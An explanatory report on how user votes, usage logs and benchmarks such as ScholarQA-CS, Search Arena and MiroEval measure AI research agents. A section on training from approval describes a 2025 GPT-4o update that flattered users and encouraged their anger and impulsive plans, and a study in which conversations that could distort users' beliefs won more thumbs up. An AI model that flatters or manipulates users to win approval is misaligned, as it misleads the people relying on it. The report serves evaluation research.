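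Even a complete set of ratings might not capture what people think. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), people rated chat models and answered interview questions about them. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the sentiment scores that software gave their interview answers.

### Errors and waiting times

Users also react to things that a report score usually leaves out, most clearly errors that prevent the agent from producing any report. Haddad and colleagues found that, among first-time Asta users, 53% came back after a successful first query but only 10% after an error.

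That 43-point difference is much larger than the 7.6 points that separated high-quality from low-quality reports, but the overall effect of errors also depends on how common they are. If both differences are taken at face value, a 5% error rate would mean about 22 fewer returning users per 1,000 newcomers, while improving every report from low to high quality would add about 76. Errors would have to affect nearly 18% of first queries to have as large an effect.

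This comparison is rough because the return rates for report quality may include experienced users. People with unusual queries might also encounter more errors and be a poor fit for Asta anyway.

A benchmark score can reflect failed runs if the testers give those runs zero points. An agent that averages 60 on completed reports and fails on 5% of the questions would then score 57. If the testers instead rerun the failed questions until they get a report, the score stays at 60. An evaluator should find out which method the testers used before comparing the score with return rates.

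Waiting time had less effect than errors, and its effect depended on the tool. The median wait was 34 seconds for Paper Finder and 129 seconds for Scholar QA. Haddad and colleagues measured churn, the share of users who made no further query. In Scholar QA, churn stayed close to 11% as long as the report arrived within five minutes. In Paper Finder, it was about a tenth higher (for example, 22% instead of 20%) when the list took more than a minute. Haddad and colleagues suggest that people expect Paper Finder to be as quick as a search engine but will wait longer for a written report.

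These figures don't isolate the effect of waiting, because harder questions may take longer and also produce worse answers. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) avoided this problem by using delays that had little to do with the questions. They studied compar:IA, a French government website that collects pairwise votes on chatbot answers. Congestion made some answers slower than others of the same length from the same model.

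In 324,029 conversations, slower answers didn't win noticeably more or fewer votes. But each doubling of the wait for the first exchange lowered the chance of a follow-up question, which averaged 22%, by 1.3 percentage points. A vote between two answers can't reflect a delay that affects both, so a team that compares two slow research agents only by pairwise votes won't detect any loss of users caused by the slowness of both agents.

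The way an answer appeared on the screen had a much larger effect on the votes. To save money, compar:IA sometimes reused a stored answer when a visitor asked a question it had already received. Fresh answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, while stored ones filled the screen almost at once. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the instant versions superficial or incorrect.

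People may give credit for work they can watch, or they may find text easier to follow when it appears gradually. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also used ordinary chatbots, and many of the repeated questions were as simple as asking for the capital of France. The penalty for instant answers was larger for texts of more than 1,500 characters (48 points) than for those under 300 (19 points), but the trend across lengths wasn't statistically clear. Anyone who collects votes on research reports should still display both reports in the same way, because a vote between a stored report and a live one could otherwise depend mostly on how each appears on the screen.

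### Whether votes reward accuracy

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on answers from chat models with web search. Anyone could take part, and the platform had users in 136 countries. The answers averaged a few hundred words, shorter than research reports, but like those reports they included citations to web pages.

To find out what went with winning, Miroyan and colleagues fitted a model of this form:

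log-odds that answer A wins = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + γ × difference between the answers

The coefficient γ measures how strongly a difference between two answers in length, number of citations or some other feature is associated with winning, after accounting for the strength of the two models. The difference is measured on a normalised scale, and a γ of zero means there is no association. For citation count, γ was 0.209. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit ahead on citations would therefore win about 55% of the time instead of 50%.

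In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did a similar analysis of 20,832 votes on answers to scientific questions. In the first phase, they recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed papers, and gave them an hour of training. The table shows γ for both platforms, with the matching win rate in brackets.

| An answer has more of this | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
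| Citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), including contradicting ones |

The last two rows matter most for accuracy. For about 800 Search Arena conversations, a language model split the answers into claims and checked each claim against the page it cited. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with winning or losing. In SciArena, supporting citations were associated with winning, while irrelevant or contradicting citations were associated with losing.

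Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational, so it doesn't prove that irrelevant citations win votes. An answer with many irrelevant citations might also cover more ground, and voters might have liked it for that. Some of these citations would have been hard to catch, because the cited page was on the right subject but the claim went slightly beyond what the page said.

Ding and colleagues provide better evidence about cause because they randomized which citations people saw. Participants trusted answers with random citations more than answers with none, but less than answers with valid citations. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. This suggests that people gave some credit for the presence of a source but also noticed its quality to some extent. Participants rated their trust in answers of at most three sentences, so the results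 might not apply to votes on long reports.

Expertise may well explain part of why accurate citations seemed to matter more to the researchers voting in SciArena than to the general public in Search Arena, but the platforms differed in other ways too. SciArena removed bold text, bullet points and other formatting, and its first voters had received training. It also gave both models the same 30 passages from scientific papers, whereas in Search Arena an answer with more citations might come from a model that had found more information. This difference alone could make citation count less important in SciArena.

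Zhao and colleagues also put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category. The combined figure could be negative mainly because researchers penalized contradictions, even if they didn't mind irrelevant sources. Another reason the win rates in the table are only roughly comparable is that one unit may not represent the same difference on both platforms.

Longer answers also won more often on both platforms, but this is hard to interpret because length isn't always padding. For factual lookups in Search Arena, the coefficient for length was 0.156, less than half the overall figure. Voters seem to have wanted less extra material when a short answer was enough.

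The Search Arena votes also contain evidence that people reward useful information. Miroyan and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chat platform, and they hid the citations. The 544 votes were close to even overall, but people preferred the version with search for factual lookups, which visible citations can't explain. In Search Arena, the version without search lost 126 votes against search models and won 90, with 99 ties.

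An apparent bias in user ratings can have a sensible explanation. In Search Arena, answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and found that the cited articles were too broad for the question or out of date. In one case, a user had asked about sports news, and the winning answer cited a more recent page from a news outlet.

Users can also have good reasons for their votes that another person can't see. Three experts reviewed 100 Search Arena votes and, leaving out ties, agreed with the user in 68% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the votes they disagreed with may have been careless, but others may have reflected the purpose of the question, which only the user knew.

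Given these results, votes are a reasonable measure of which answer people find more useful, but a poor substitute for checking citations. If agent A wins more votes and agent B has higher citation accuracy, both results can be correct. An evaluator can check whether A's lead remains among voters who know the subject, or after controlling for answer length and citation count.

### When a developer trains on approval

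Misreading user feedback does more harm when a developer also uses it to train the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. GPT-4o was a chat model, not a research agent. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which probably contributed to the problem. The update had done well in offline evaluations and users in a small trial had liked it, so neither revealed the problem. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

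Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a related pattern in conversations with Claude, another chat model. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms got a higher share of thumbs up than average. These ratings came only from people who chose to give feedback, so users who later regretted such a conversation or stopped using Claude may not appear in them.

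## A worked comparison: Ai2 Scholar QA

The Scholar QA paper reports benchmark scores, a blind comparison of two versions and nine weeks of user feedback, so the three can be compared. When the developers switched to a newer language model, the benchmark total barely changed, although they strongly preferred the new reports.

### How ScholarQA-CS scores a report

The 61.9 comes from ScholarQA-CS, a benchmark introduced in *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024). Experts with PhDs in computer science wrote 100 questions that take several papers to answer. For each question, two other experts searched the literature and listed the key ingredients of a correct answer, sorted into must-haves and nice-to-haves. They could revise the list after reading answers from four AI systems. The average question has 4.4 ingredients.

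An LLM judge marks each ingredient from 0 to 1, and a must-have counts twice as much as a nice-to-have. These marks make up 60% of the score. The other 40% comes from general criteria that apply to every question: length, expertise, citations and supporting excerpts.

Suppose the mosquito question had two must-haves, naming an interval and linking it to how fast the insects develop, and one nice-to-have, distinguishing routine monitoring from an outbreak. A report that names an interval, partly links it to insect development and doesn't mention outbreaks would score (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 5 = 0.6, or 60 out of 100. If it scored 75 on the general part, its total would be 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 75 = 66.

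Asai and colleagues had two experts write separate rubrics for ten of the questions, then scored the four AI systems' answers with each. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.79, which fell to 0.60 when the general criteria were excluded. Those criteria are the same in every rubric, so they raise the correlation whether or not the experts agree. The lower figure is a better guide to how much the scores depend on the expert, though ten questions is a very small sample.

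### What the total rewards

Singh and colleagues published the total and the rubric part for each system. The general part follows from those two numbers:

general part = (total − 0.6 × rubric part) ÷ 0.4

| System | Rubric part | General part (calculated) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar QA with Claude 3.7 | 58.0 | 67.8 | 61.9 |
| Scholar QA with Claude 3.5 | 52.6 | 74.4 | 61.3 |
| STORM | 54.2 | 67.5 | 59.5 |
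| Claude 3.7 without search | 61.5 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 49.3 | 59.8 | 53.5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 38.7 | 74.0 | 52.8 |
| PaperQA2 | 38.7 | 70.5 | 51.4 |

Scholar QA had the highest total score, but Claude 3.7, answering from memory, covered more of the rubric than Scholar QA did with the same model. Scholar QA's six-point lead over Claude 3.7 alone comes entirely from the general part of the score.

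Singh and colleagues explain that the benchmark rewards citations and evidence as a measure of trust. This is reasonable, since a reader can't check an answer without sources. But the higher total isn't evidence that searching made the answers more complete.

The general part also seems to reward having citations more than getting them right. Perplexity's agent did about as well on it as Scholar QA with Claude 3.5, but scored 25.2 to Scholar QA's 52.1 on a separate check of whether citations supported the text. That check isn't part of the total, and it counts every sentence as a claim, even those without a citation.

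### The change from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7

With the newer model, Scholar QA's total rose by only 0.6 points. The two parts of the score moved in opposite directions:

- Rubric part: 0.6 × (58.0 − 52.6) = +3.24
- General part: 0.4 × (67.8 − 74.4) = −2.64
- Total: 3.24 − 2.64 = +0.60

The reports covered noticeably more of what the experts had asked for, but lower scores on the general criteria offset most of that gain, leaving the total nearly flat. Singh and colleagues don't report separate scores for each general criterion, so the drop could come from length, expertise, citations or excerpts. Citations are a plausible cause because the score on the separate citation check also fell, from 52.1 to 48.1.

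A difference of 0.6 would be hard to interpret in any case. Asai and colleagues reported a total of 57.7 for OpenScholar with GPT-4o. When Singh and colleagues reran the evaluation, they got 53.5, and they attribute the 4.2-point difference to variation between runs of the judge.

The blind comparison gave a much clearer result. Singh and colleagues compared anonymous reports from the two versions and preferred Claude 3.7's in 17 of 18 cases. If they had no preference, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about once in 7,000 tries. The exact 95% confidence interval for how often they would choose Claude 3.7 runs from 73% to 99.9%, so 18 votes are enough to rule out a slight preference among these voters.

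The interval assumes that the votes were independent. Singh and colleagues don't report how many of them voted or whether several people judged the same pair. Multiple votes from one person or on one pair could make the real uncertainty larger.

It also doesn't cover the difference between these voters and ordinary users, which matters more. Anonymity kept the voters from favouring the newer model by name, but they had built the system and probably shared ideas about what its reports should look like. They may also have been less bothered by weak citations than someone relying on the answer. Their votes match the rubric part of the benchmark, which is useful evidence that the content improved, but they don't show that users noticed.

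User ratings could have helped settle this if the paper had reported them separately for each model. Price (2025), in *New Experimental AI-Based Research Tool For Literature Reviews*, covered the launch of Scholar QA on January 21, 2025. Claude 3.7 came out in late February, so the nine weeks of feedback probably include ratings of reports written by both models. If each model had received half of the 2,433 thumbs ratings, the margin of error on the difference in approval would have been about three percentage points.

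### A newer judge

Singh and colleagues scored the reports with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When they repeated the evaluation with the November 2024 version, the totals for the two Scholar QA versions became 67.1 and 67.2.

| Judge | Model in Scholar QA | Rubric part | General part (calculated) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Claude 3.5 | 52.6 | 74.4 | 61.3 |
| August 2024 | Claude 3.7 | 58.0 | 67.8 | 61.9 |
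| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 | 61.3 | 75.8 | 67.1 |
| November 2024 | Claude 3.7 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 67.2 |

Changing the judge raised the totals by 5.8 and 5.3 points, about nine times as much as changing the model that wrote the reports. Nearly all the increase was in the rubric part, so the newer judge apparently had a lower threshold for deciding that a report contained a required point. A team that tested Claude 3.5 with the old judge and Claude 3.7 with the new one would have seen a gain of 5.9 points, almost all of it due to the change of judge.

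With both judges, Claude 3.7 raised the rubric score, by 5.4 points with one and 6.0 with the other, but a loss on the general criteria nearly cancelled the gain. The research systems also kept their order when the judge changed, but among the models without search, o1-mini overtook Claude 3.7.

### Nine weeks of user feedback

In its first nine weeks, Scholar QA received 30,200 questions from 8,219 visitors. The average report had about 2,400 words and cost 50 cents to produce. About half of the questions asked for a detailed account of one topic, and about a sixth asked for a comparison of earlier work. Singh and colleagues counted 1,075 users who asked questions on at least two days within a 30-day period. This repeat use is some evidence, independent of the thumbs ratings, that people found the tool useful.

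Of the 2,433 thumbs ratings, 85% were positive, or roughly 2,070 up and 365 down. Users can rate the whole report, each section and each table separately, and it isn't entirely clear which of these ratings the count includes. Singh and colleagues illustrate the count with the buttons for the whole report but don't state whether it excludes the others.

If every rating was for a whole report, and no report got more than one, users rated about 8% of reports. In the later Asta log, they rated fewer than 2%. The difference could arise if the earlier total includes ratings of sections and tables, since an average of four ratings per rated report would reduce the 8% to 2%. In that case, the 85% would also give extra weight to the people who gave the most ratings. But early users may have been more willing to give feedback, and the later figure also covers Paper Finder.

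The written comments are more helpful for finding out what was wrong. Singh and colleagues read 383 neutral or negative ones and sorted them into five kinds, listed here from most to least common:

1. requests for more detail
2. incorrect or missing references
3. off-topic answers or misunderstood questions
4. general remarks about quality
5. problems with language or format

The paper gives the order of the complaints but not the number of each kind. Its examples are specific enough to act on. One user pointed out that the first cited source was about cholesterol in rabbits, not rats. Another complained that the articles weren't from top journals. A third had asked about mobilization, a physiotherapy technique, and got an answer about exercise therapy. A fourth wrote that the sections "address the general setting, but not the specific question I asked."

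The two most common complaints fit the benchmark results fairly well. Users most often asked for more detail, and a rubric score of 58 means that the reports missed a good deal of what experts wanted. The complaints about references fit the low score on the citation check. A developer would have found both problems from these two scores alone, but not from the total of 61.9.

The benchmark was less suited to finding the third problem. A report that doesn't answer the question would usually lose rubric points, but one that contains the answer among several irrelevant sections might not lose any. The examples also come from outside computer science, the only field in the benchmark. At launch, the Allen Institute, or Ai2, expected the tool to be most useful in fields whose researchers post most of their papers on arXiv, a free online archive. These include computer science but not physiotherapy.

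Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, released a successor, ScholarQA-CS2, that addresses some of these gaps. As Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, explain, it uses questions from real users and averages four measures:

- the share of required points that the report covers
- the share of paragraphs that directly address the question
- the share of citations that support their claims
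- the share of claims that their citations fully support

Hwang and colleagues added the second measure after noticing that research agents strayed off topic more often than they made things up, which matches the complaints. Length and expertise no longer earn points. But the final score is still an average, so a ten-point gain in coverage and a ten-point loss in supported claims would cancel out, as they did in the old total.

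### The introduction that the benchmark asked for

The benchmark also influenced the design of Scholar QA. During early tests, Singh and colleagues noticed that the rubrics for more than 30% of the benchmark's questions required background information, even though the question might not call for it, so they changed Scholar QA's instructions to make every report open with a background section.

Singh and colleagues don't report the score before this change, but a rough calculation shows the change could have mattered. If one of the 4.4 ingredients in each of those questions was background, and Scholar QA went from no marks to full marks on it, the average total would rise by 0.3 × 60 ÷ 4.4, or about four points. Scholar QA's lead over STORM was only 2.4 points. Because Singh and colleagues used the benchmark's rubrics to guide the design and then reported results on the same benchmark, Scholar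 QA's score may overstate how well it would do on new questions.

Some of the demand for background may have come from the instructions to the experts who wrote the rubrics. Asai and colleagues gave them an example of a key ingredient that called for the answer to briefly define two kinds of model "near the beginning". Experts who followed this example closely might have asked for more definitions than they would want in a report for themselves.

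The later usage data suggest that users may not have wanted the background. They skipped the introduction in 43% of cases, and Haddad and colleagues also found that they opened the second section more often than any other. They did so even though the introduction is ready first, after about 50 seconds, and someone watching the report appear has nothing else to open for a while.

The data don't establish that Scholar QA's developers added the introduction for the benchmark when users didn't need it. Users opened it 57% of the time, and many returned to it from later sections, perhaps because they had met an unfamiliar term. One user asked the developers to "develop more the introduction". Some of those who skipped it may have got all the background they needed from its one-sentence summary.

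The skipping does show that many users don't always need a full introduction, but the old benchmark rewards one regardless of who is reading. Under ScholarQA-CS2, the same introduction might lose points if the judge decides its paragraphs don't directly address the question.

An unwanted introduction also causes a small delay, since users who skip it still have to wait for Scholar QA to write it. The developers could test whether it is worth the wait by randomly leaving it out of some reports and comparing ratings, complaints and return visits. They could also compare users who ask about a new field with those who ask about their own, since an average over both groups could hide a benefit to newcomers.

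## Checking whether the benchmark asks what users ask

Scholar QA's benchmark covers only computer science, but its users also asked about rats and physiotherapy. An evaluator can look for this kind of mismatch by sorting the benchmark's questions and a sample of live queries into the same categories, then comparing each category's share of the two sets. This check doesn't require new reports or users.

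### What people typed into Asta

Haddad and colleagues had a language model label 30,000 queries from Asta and Semantic Scholar, an ordinary academic search engine. On Asta, Scholar QA queries averaged 37 words and Paper Finder queries 17, compared with about five on Semantic Scholar. A small number of very long queries raise the Asta averages. The most common style on both Asta tools was still a few keywords, such as "piracetam efficacy".

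The labels also cover what people wanted. These are the ten most common purposes in Scholar QA:

| What the user wanted | Share of queries |
|---|---|
| An overview of a broad topic | 51.6% |
| An explanation of a concept | 28.2% |
| A cause, effect or relationship | 19.1% |
| A specific fact | 12.6% |
| Guidance on a method or procedure | 9.1% |
| A comparison | 7.3% |
| A draft of an academic document | 6.2% |
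| A source for a claim | 5.7% |
| A review limited to certain years, journals or methods | 5.6% |
| Gaps or limitations in existing research | 5.2% |

A query could have several labels, so the percentages in the full list add up to about 164%. The question about how often to collect mosquitoes counts as guidance on a procedure.

Users also put constraints on what they wanted. About 42% of Asta queries specified a method or type of study, 11% specified the quality of the publications, and 5% specified dates. The average Scholar QA query had 0.8 constraints, compared with 0.15 on Semantic Scholar.

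Some requests barely resemble benchmark questions. One person wanted a 17,000-word theoretical framework on the schooling of rural girls, with citations in a particular style. Another pasted in part of an unfinished paper and asked for more references from three named computing venues. A third supplied a template with more than 15 fields to fill in about the heart drug sacubitril. Others asked for whole sections of a master's thesis. However, drafting accounts for only about one query in 16.

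### Which requests led to fewer clicks

Haddad and colleagues estimated how each kind of request affected the odds that a user would click through to a paper, after accounting for the user's earlier activity. An odds ratio above 1 means that users were more likely to click after that kind of request than after otherwise similar requests that were not of that kind.

| Tool | Kind of request | Odds ratio |
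|---|---|---|
| Scholar QA | Long context, often pasted from a draft | 1.47 |
| Scholar QA | Explanation of a concept | 1.29 |
| Scholar QA | A required citation format | 0.62 |
| Paper Finder | A source for a claim | 1.17 |
| Paper Finder | Overview of a broad topic | 1.12 |
| Paper Finder | Limits on dates | 0.82 |
| Paper Finder | Available data or other resources | 0.61 |
| Paper Finder | Writing or expanding text | 0.47 |

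If users clicked through from 5% of comparable Scholar QA reports, an odds ratio of 1.47 would raise that rate to 7.2%, and an odds ratio of 0.62 would lower it to 3.2%.

Some of these differences may have little to do with quality, since someone who wants finished text may never open a paper, even if the text is good. The low figures could still plausibly reflect poor service, since the tools' design explains some of them. Scholar QA has one fixed citation format, so it couldn't provide another on request, and Paper Finder isn't meant to write text. Some of the requested datasets may not exist.

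A benchmark made up of overview questions would miss all of these problems, so its score could rise while users who need formatted citations keep complaining.

### How the mix changes

Broad exploration made up 61.2% of users' first queries, 55.6% of their second to tenth, and 53.5% of later ones. Requests for a source to support a claim rose from 6.3% to 9.7% over the same stages, and requirements about method rose from 41.8% to 47.2%. Haddad and colleagues conclude that people learn to ask more targeted questions.

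Another possibility is that people who ask broad questions are more likely to leave. The first stage covers every user's first query, but the last stage includes only users who stayed. If 10% of users stay and 53.5% of their queries are broad from the start, then 62.1% of first queries from those who leave must be broad to give the overall figure of 61.2%. That difference of less than nine points would produce the whole decline even if no one changed how they ask.

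Haddad and colleagues describe the stages as following the same users over time. That would rule out this explanation if the first-stage figure included only people who later became experienced. Their figures for how many people stayed also conflict. They report in one passage that fewer than 10% of users made ten or more queries. In another, they report that two-thirds made more than one query and over half of those made more than 15, which would be at least a third of all users. The Allen Institute could test the explanation by comparing the first queries of people who stayed with those of people who left.

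The mix of queries a benchmark should match depends on which users the team wants to serve. A team that wants to keep newcomers should look at first queries, because many people never make another. A team with paying regulars might care more about later queries. A simple count of all queries gives regulars more weight, since someone who asks 50 questions counts 50 times. It may also understate demand for things the agent does badly, because people may stop asking for them.

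Queries are changing outside research agents too. On Semantic Scholar, the average query grew from 4.8 words in 2022 to more than six in 2025. The share of queries with at least one constraint rose from 7% to 10%, and the share that mentioned a relationship between concepts rose from 65% to 78%. Haddad and colleagues suspect that experience with AI tools has raised people's expectations. A set of questions that matched live queries in 2022 would have been too simple by 2025.

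### How much of a user's question reaches the benchmark

Many benchmarks for research agents draw on real users in some way, but a benchmark may take only its topics from them. Du and colleagues began DeepResearch Bench with 96,147 queries that people had typed into a chatbot with web search. A language model kept the 44,019 that seemed to need several rounds of searching and analysis, then sorted them into 22 topics. They divided 100 tasks among the topics in roughly the same proportions and asked specialists to write new, highly challenging questions on each topic.

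The benchmark therefore matches the topics of the queries that passed the filter, but it isn't designed to match their length, wording or purpose. The finance tasks could all be long market analyses even if many of the finance queries were requests for a simple comparison of two products.

A survey can show what people want from a research agent as well as which topics they ask about. For *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) asked people what questions they would give such an agent. About half were general users, and the rest were researchers or business professionals. The most common answers were requests to understand a topic (24.5%), gather information widely (22.8%) or rank the top items of some kind (16.7%). Specialists then drafted 100 tasks to fit the survey results.

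Unlike a log, a survey can reach people who have never used the product, but respondents may not predict well what they will type when they have a deadline. The right mix of questions depends on the product. Only 4.3% of the survey questions called for a literature review. That share might suit a test of a general agent, but it would be strange for testing one that searches scientific papers.

*MiroEval* (2026), by the MiroMind Team, bases its tasks more closely on individual queries. Language models wrote 65 of its 100 tasks after analysing queries from a private trial of MiroMind's research agent. The models replaced names and produced new questions with a similar mix of topics and complexity, so no original query appears in the benchmark. For the other 35 tasks, a model generated 180 questions from recent web headlines, using anonymised user queries as examples. Automatic filters reduced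 these to 50, and the team selected the final 35.

The 100 tasks in *DRACO*, a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, started as requests to the company's research agent. Perplexity sampled 1,000 difficult English requests from September and October 2025, counting a request as difficult if the user gave the answer a thumbs down or expressed dissatisfaction afterwards. A language model removed personal information and ambiguity from each request, then added details about the user, the desired output and the scope. After another filter, Perplexity chose 100 tasks to match the mix of subjects its users ask about.

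These additions can greatly change a request. One request began as about 20 words on tax-efficient investing with an irregular freelance income. The final version has more than 130 words and describes the user as a 42-year-old graphic designer in Toronto with two children, an income of 95,000 Canadian dollars and three types of savings account to choose between. The short version refers to "my situation" without describing it, so any useful answer would need some such details. The final task supplies them and tests whether an agent can use them, so it doesn't test whether the agent would notice they were missing, which the original user would have needed.

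Perplexity chose these kinds of additions because requests with more context and a clearer scope tended to succeed on its service. The additions therefore made DRACO's tasks, which began as requests that had disappointed users, more like the requests that had satisfied them. The DRACO paper acknowledges that the additions may make tasks too specific and reduce the natural variety of user queries.

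Developers can also use queries as people wrote them. The test set in *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) includes 70 authentic queries, ten from each of seven general subjects, and 40 expert-written questions on law and finance. The developers selected the authentic queries by hand for quality and variety, so messy or repetitive ones were probably less likely to be included. Taking ten from each subject also gives a subject people rarely ask about as much weight as a common one.

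### What filtering, privacy and clarity take away

Du and colleagues' filter removed 54% of the queries. This makes sense for a chatbot log, where many queries have nothing to do with research. But people also ask research agents simple questions. In 12.6% of Scholar QA queries, for example, the user wanted a specific fact. A benchmark without simple questions can't detect an agent that buries a one-line answer in a long report. MiroEval's filters also removed generated questions that a model could answer well without searching, and DRACO dropped tasks that seemed too easy or lacked clear criteria for success.

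Privacy rules can remove particular kinds of request. The MiroMind Team discarded queries that contained personal communications, confidential documents or private financial records. A draft of an unpublished paper could easily count as confidential, so filters like this may remove queries with pasted drafts, which were common enough in Asta to need their own category. But Haddad and colleagues lost less than 1% of the Asta data when they dropped every query that a model flagged for personal information. The share removed would probably be higher for questions about someone's health or taxes.

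Removing ambiguity affects far more queries. Wang and colleagues asked two research agents what they would need to clarify about each draft question, and specialists then added the answers. Their guidelines for reviewers give "How has LLM technology evolved and what are the current trends?" as an example of a question to revise or reject, because it is too broad and doesn't specify a time period or an audience. Yet broad overviews make up half of Scholar QA's queries.

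Rejecting such a question makes sense because agents can reasonably interpret it in different ways. One might cover five years of technical progress and another the past six months of products. A rubric written for one interpretation would penalise the other. Clear questions make the comparison fairer, but they don't test how well an agent can guess what a user meant.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, measured how much skill at writing specific questions matters. They first collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers using the research agent DR Tulu. In 176 cases where the researchers rewrote a question after seeing an answer, the final version contained information that the original lacked. The missing information concerned scope, such as a period or population, in 45% of cases, a technical term in 37%, and preferences about the answer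 in 33%. Some questions lacked more than one of these.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from existing benchmark questions, including those of DeepResearch Bench. For example, the mosquito question would lose its scope if it became "How often should I collect mosquitoes?", and an agent might write about malaria instead of dengue. Three agents answered both versions of each question, and an LLM judge scored all the answers against the complete version.

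Removing the scope or a technical term from a question significantly lowered rubric scores for most combinations of agent and benchmark, while removing preferences usually had a smaller effect. The share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly, even when all three kinds of detail were missing. A report can therefore have sound citations and still answer a different question from the one the user meant. A team that tests only complete questions and checks only citations would have no warning that users might complain about this.

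Agents that scored higher on the complete questions also tended to lose more points when details were missing. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, two smaller models trained for research, beat GPT-5.4 equipped with search tools on the complete questions, but they generally lost more points than it did on the incomplete ones. A benchmark of carefully specified questions could therefore exaggerate their lead over GPT-5.4 in everyday use.

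Some of the loss was inevitable because the judge graded answers against details the agents never received. A real user who asks a vague question may be happy with a general answer. The original queries came from only three people, so the percentages may not apply to other users.

### MiroEval's two sets of questions

If the source of the questions strongly affected which agent looked best, MiroEval should show it. Its 70 text-only tasks include 35 that derive from user queries and 35 that a model generated from headlines. The MiroMind Team scored 13 agents on both sets for the quality of the report, the accuracy of its claims and the research process. These are the overall scores for six of them:

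| Agent | User-derived questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 76.0 | 79.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 74.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro Deep Research | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 Research | 67.4 | 68.0 |
| Grok Deep Research | 62.9 | 57.7 |
| Doubao Deep Research | 57.3 | 64.0 |

Every agent except Grok scored lower on the user-derived questions, and the average across all 13 agents was 2.8 points lower. The MiroMind Team suggests that questions inspired by real needs have less clearly defined goals and use more specialised language.

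The order of the agents hardly changed, however. Of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 agents, 69 have the same order on both sets, eight are reversed, and one is tied on the user-derived questions. The rank correlation is about 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is evidence against any strong claim that generated questions give the wrong ranking. A team that wanted to separate strong agents from weak ones could have used either set.

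Choosing between the agents near the top is harder. MiroThinker-H1, which comes from the same group as the benchmark, leads OpenAI's agent by 1.8 points on the user-derived questions and trails it by 0.3 on the generated ones. With only 35 questions in each set, neither difference is large enough to show which agent is better.

The two sets also have more in common than their names suggest. Language models wrote both, using user queries as examples for the generated questions, and the same judges scored all the answers. Rankings were similar for these two kinds of polished question, but they might change more with queries exactly as people typed them.

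In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared generated questions with ones that people had written. They tested the search component of a chatbot for a university faculty, not a research agent. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions in a survey. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, and the students' questions averaged 6.8. One student wrote "Timetable?", while a generated question might ask what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester.

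Three versions of the search component put the right page among the top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, but for only 53% to 55% of the students' questions. The version that did best on the generated questions found the right page for 87 of the 165 student questions that had one, while a faster version found it for 90. A difference of three questions is too small to show that the ranking changed. But a team that relied on the generated questions would have chosen the slower version for an advantage that didn't appear with the students' questions.

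### Reweighting the score

If a benchmark contains the right kinds of question in the wrong proportions, an evaluator can recalculate its score. The method is to average the results within each category, multiply each average by that category's share of live queries, and add them up. Here is an invented example with two agents and three kinds of query:

| Kind of query | Agent A | Agent B | Share of benchmark | Share of live queries |
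|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis of many sources | 80 | 72 | 90% | 50% |
| Lookup of a fact | 50 | 75 | 5% | 30% |
| Drafting of text | 40 | 70 | 5% | 20% |

With the benchmark's shares, agent A leads:

- A: 0.90 × 80 + 0.05 × 50 + 0.05 × 40 = 76.5
- B: 0.90 × 72 + 0.05 × 75 + 0.05 × 70 = 72.1

With the live shares, agent B leads by more than nine points:

- A: 0.50 × 80 + 0.30 × 50 + 0.20 × 40 = 63.0
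- B: 0.50 × 72 + 0.30 × 75 + 0.20 × 70 = 72.5

The agents and the judge's marks stayed the same, so if users preferred B, the benchmark's choice of questions could explain the whole divergence. The evaluator can also calculate how much the mix of queries must change before the ranking does. If the remaining queries are split evenly between lookup and drafting, A leads only when synthesis makes up more than about 77% of all queries. An evaluator who knows that synthesis makes up between 40% and 60% of live queries doesn't need a more exact figure, because B leads across that range.

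But reweighting makes the score less certain. If the benchmark has 100 questions, five are lookups and five are drafting tasks, and reweighting makes those ten count for half of the total. If scores vary equally within each category, the new total is about as uncertain as a plain average over 35 questions. Adding 20 more lookup and drafting questions would reduce this uncertainty more than adding 100 synthesis questions.

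The categories also must not overlap. The Asta shares can't serve as weights directly because one query can count as a broad overview, a comparison and a request for a draft. An evaluator would first have to assign each query one main purpose, and should apply the same rule to the benchmark questions.

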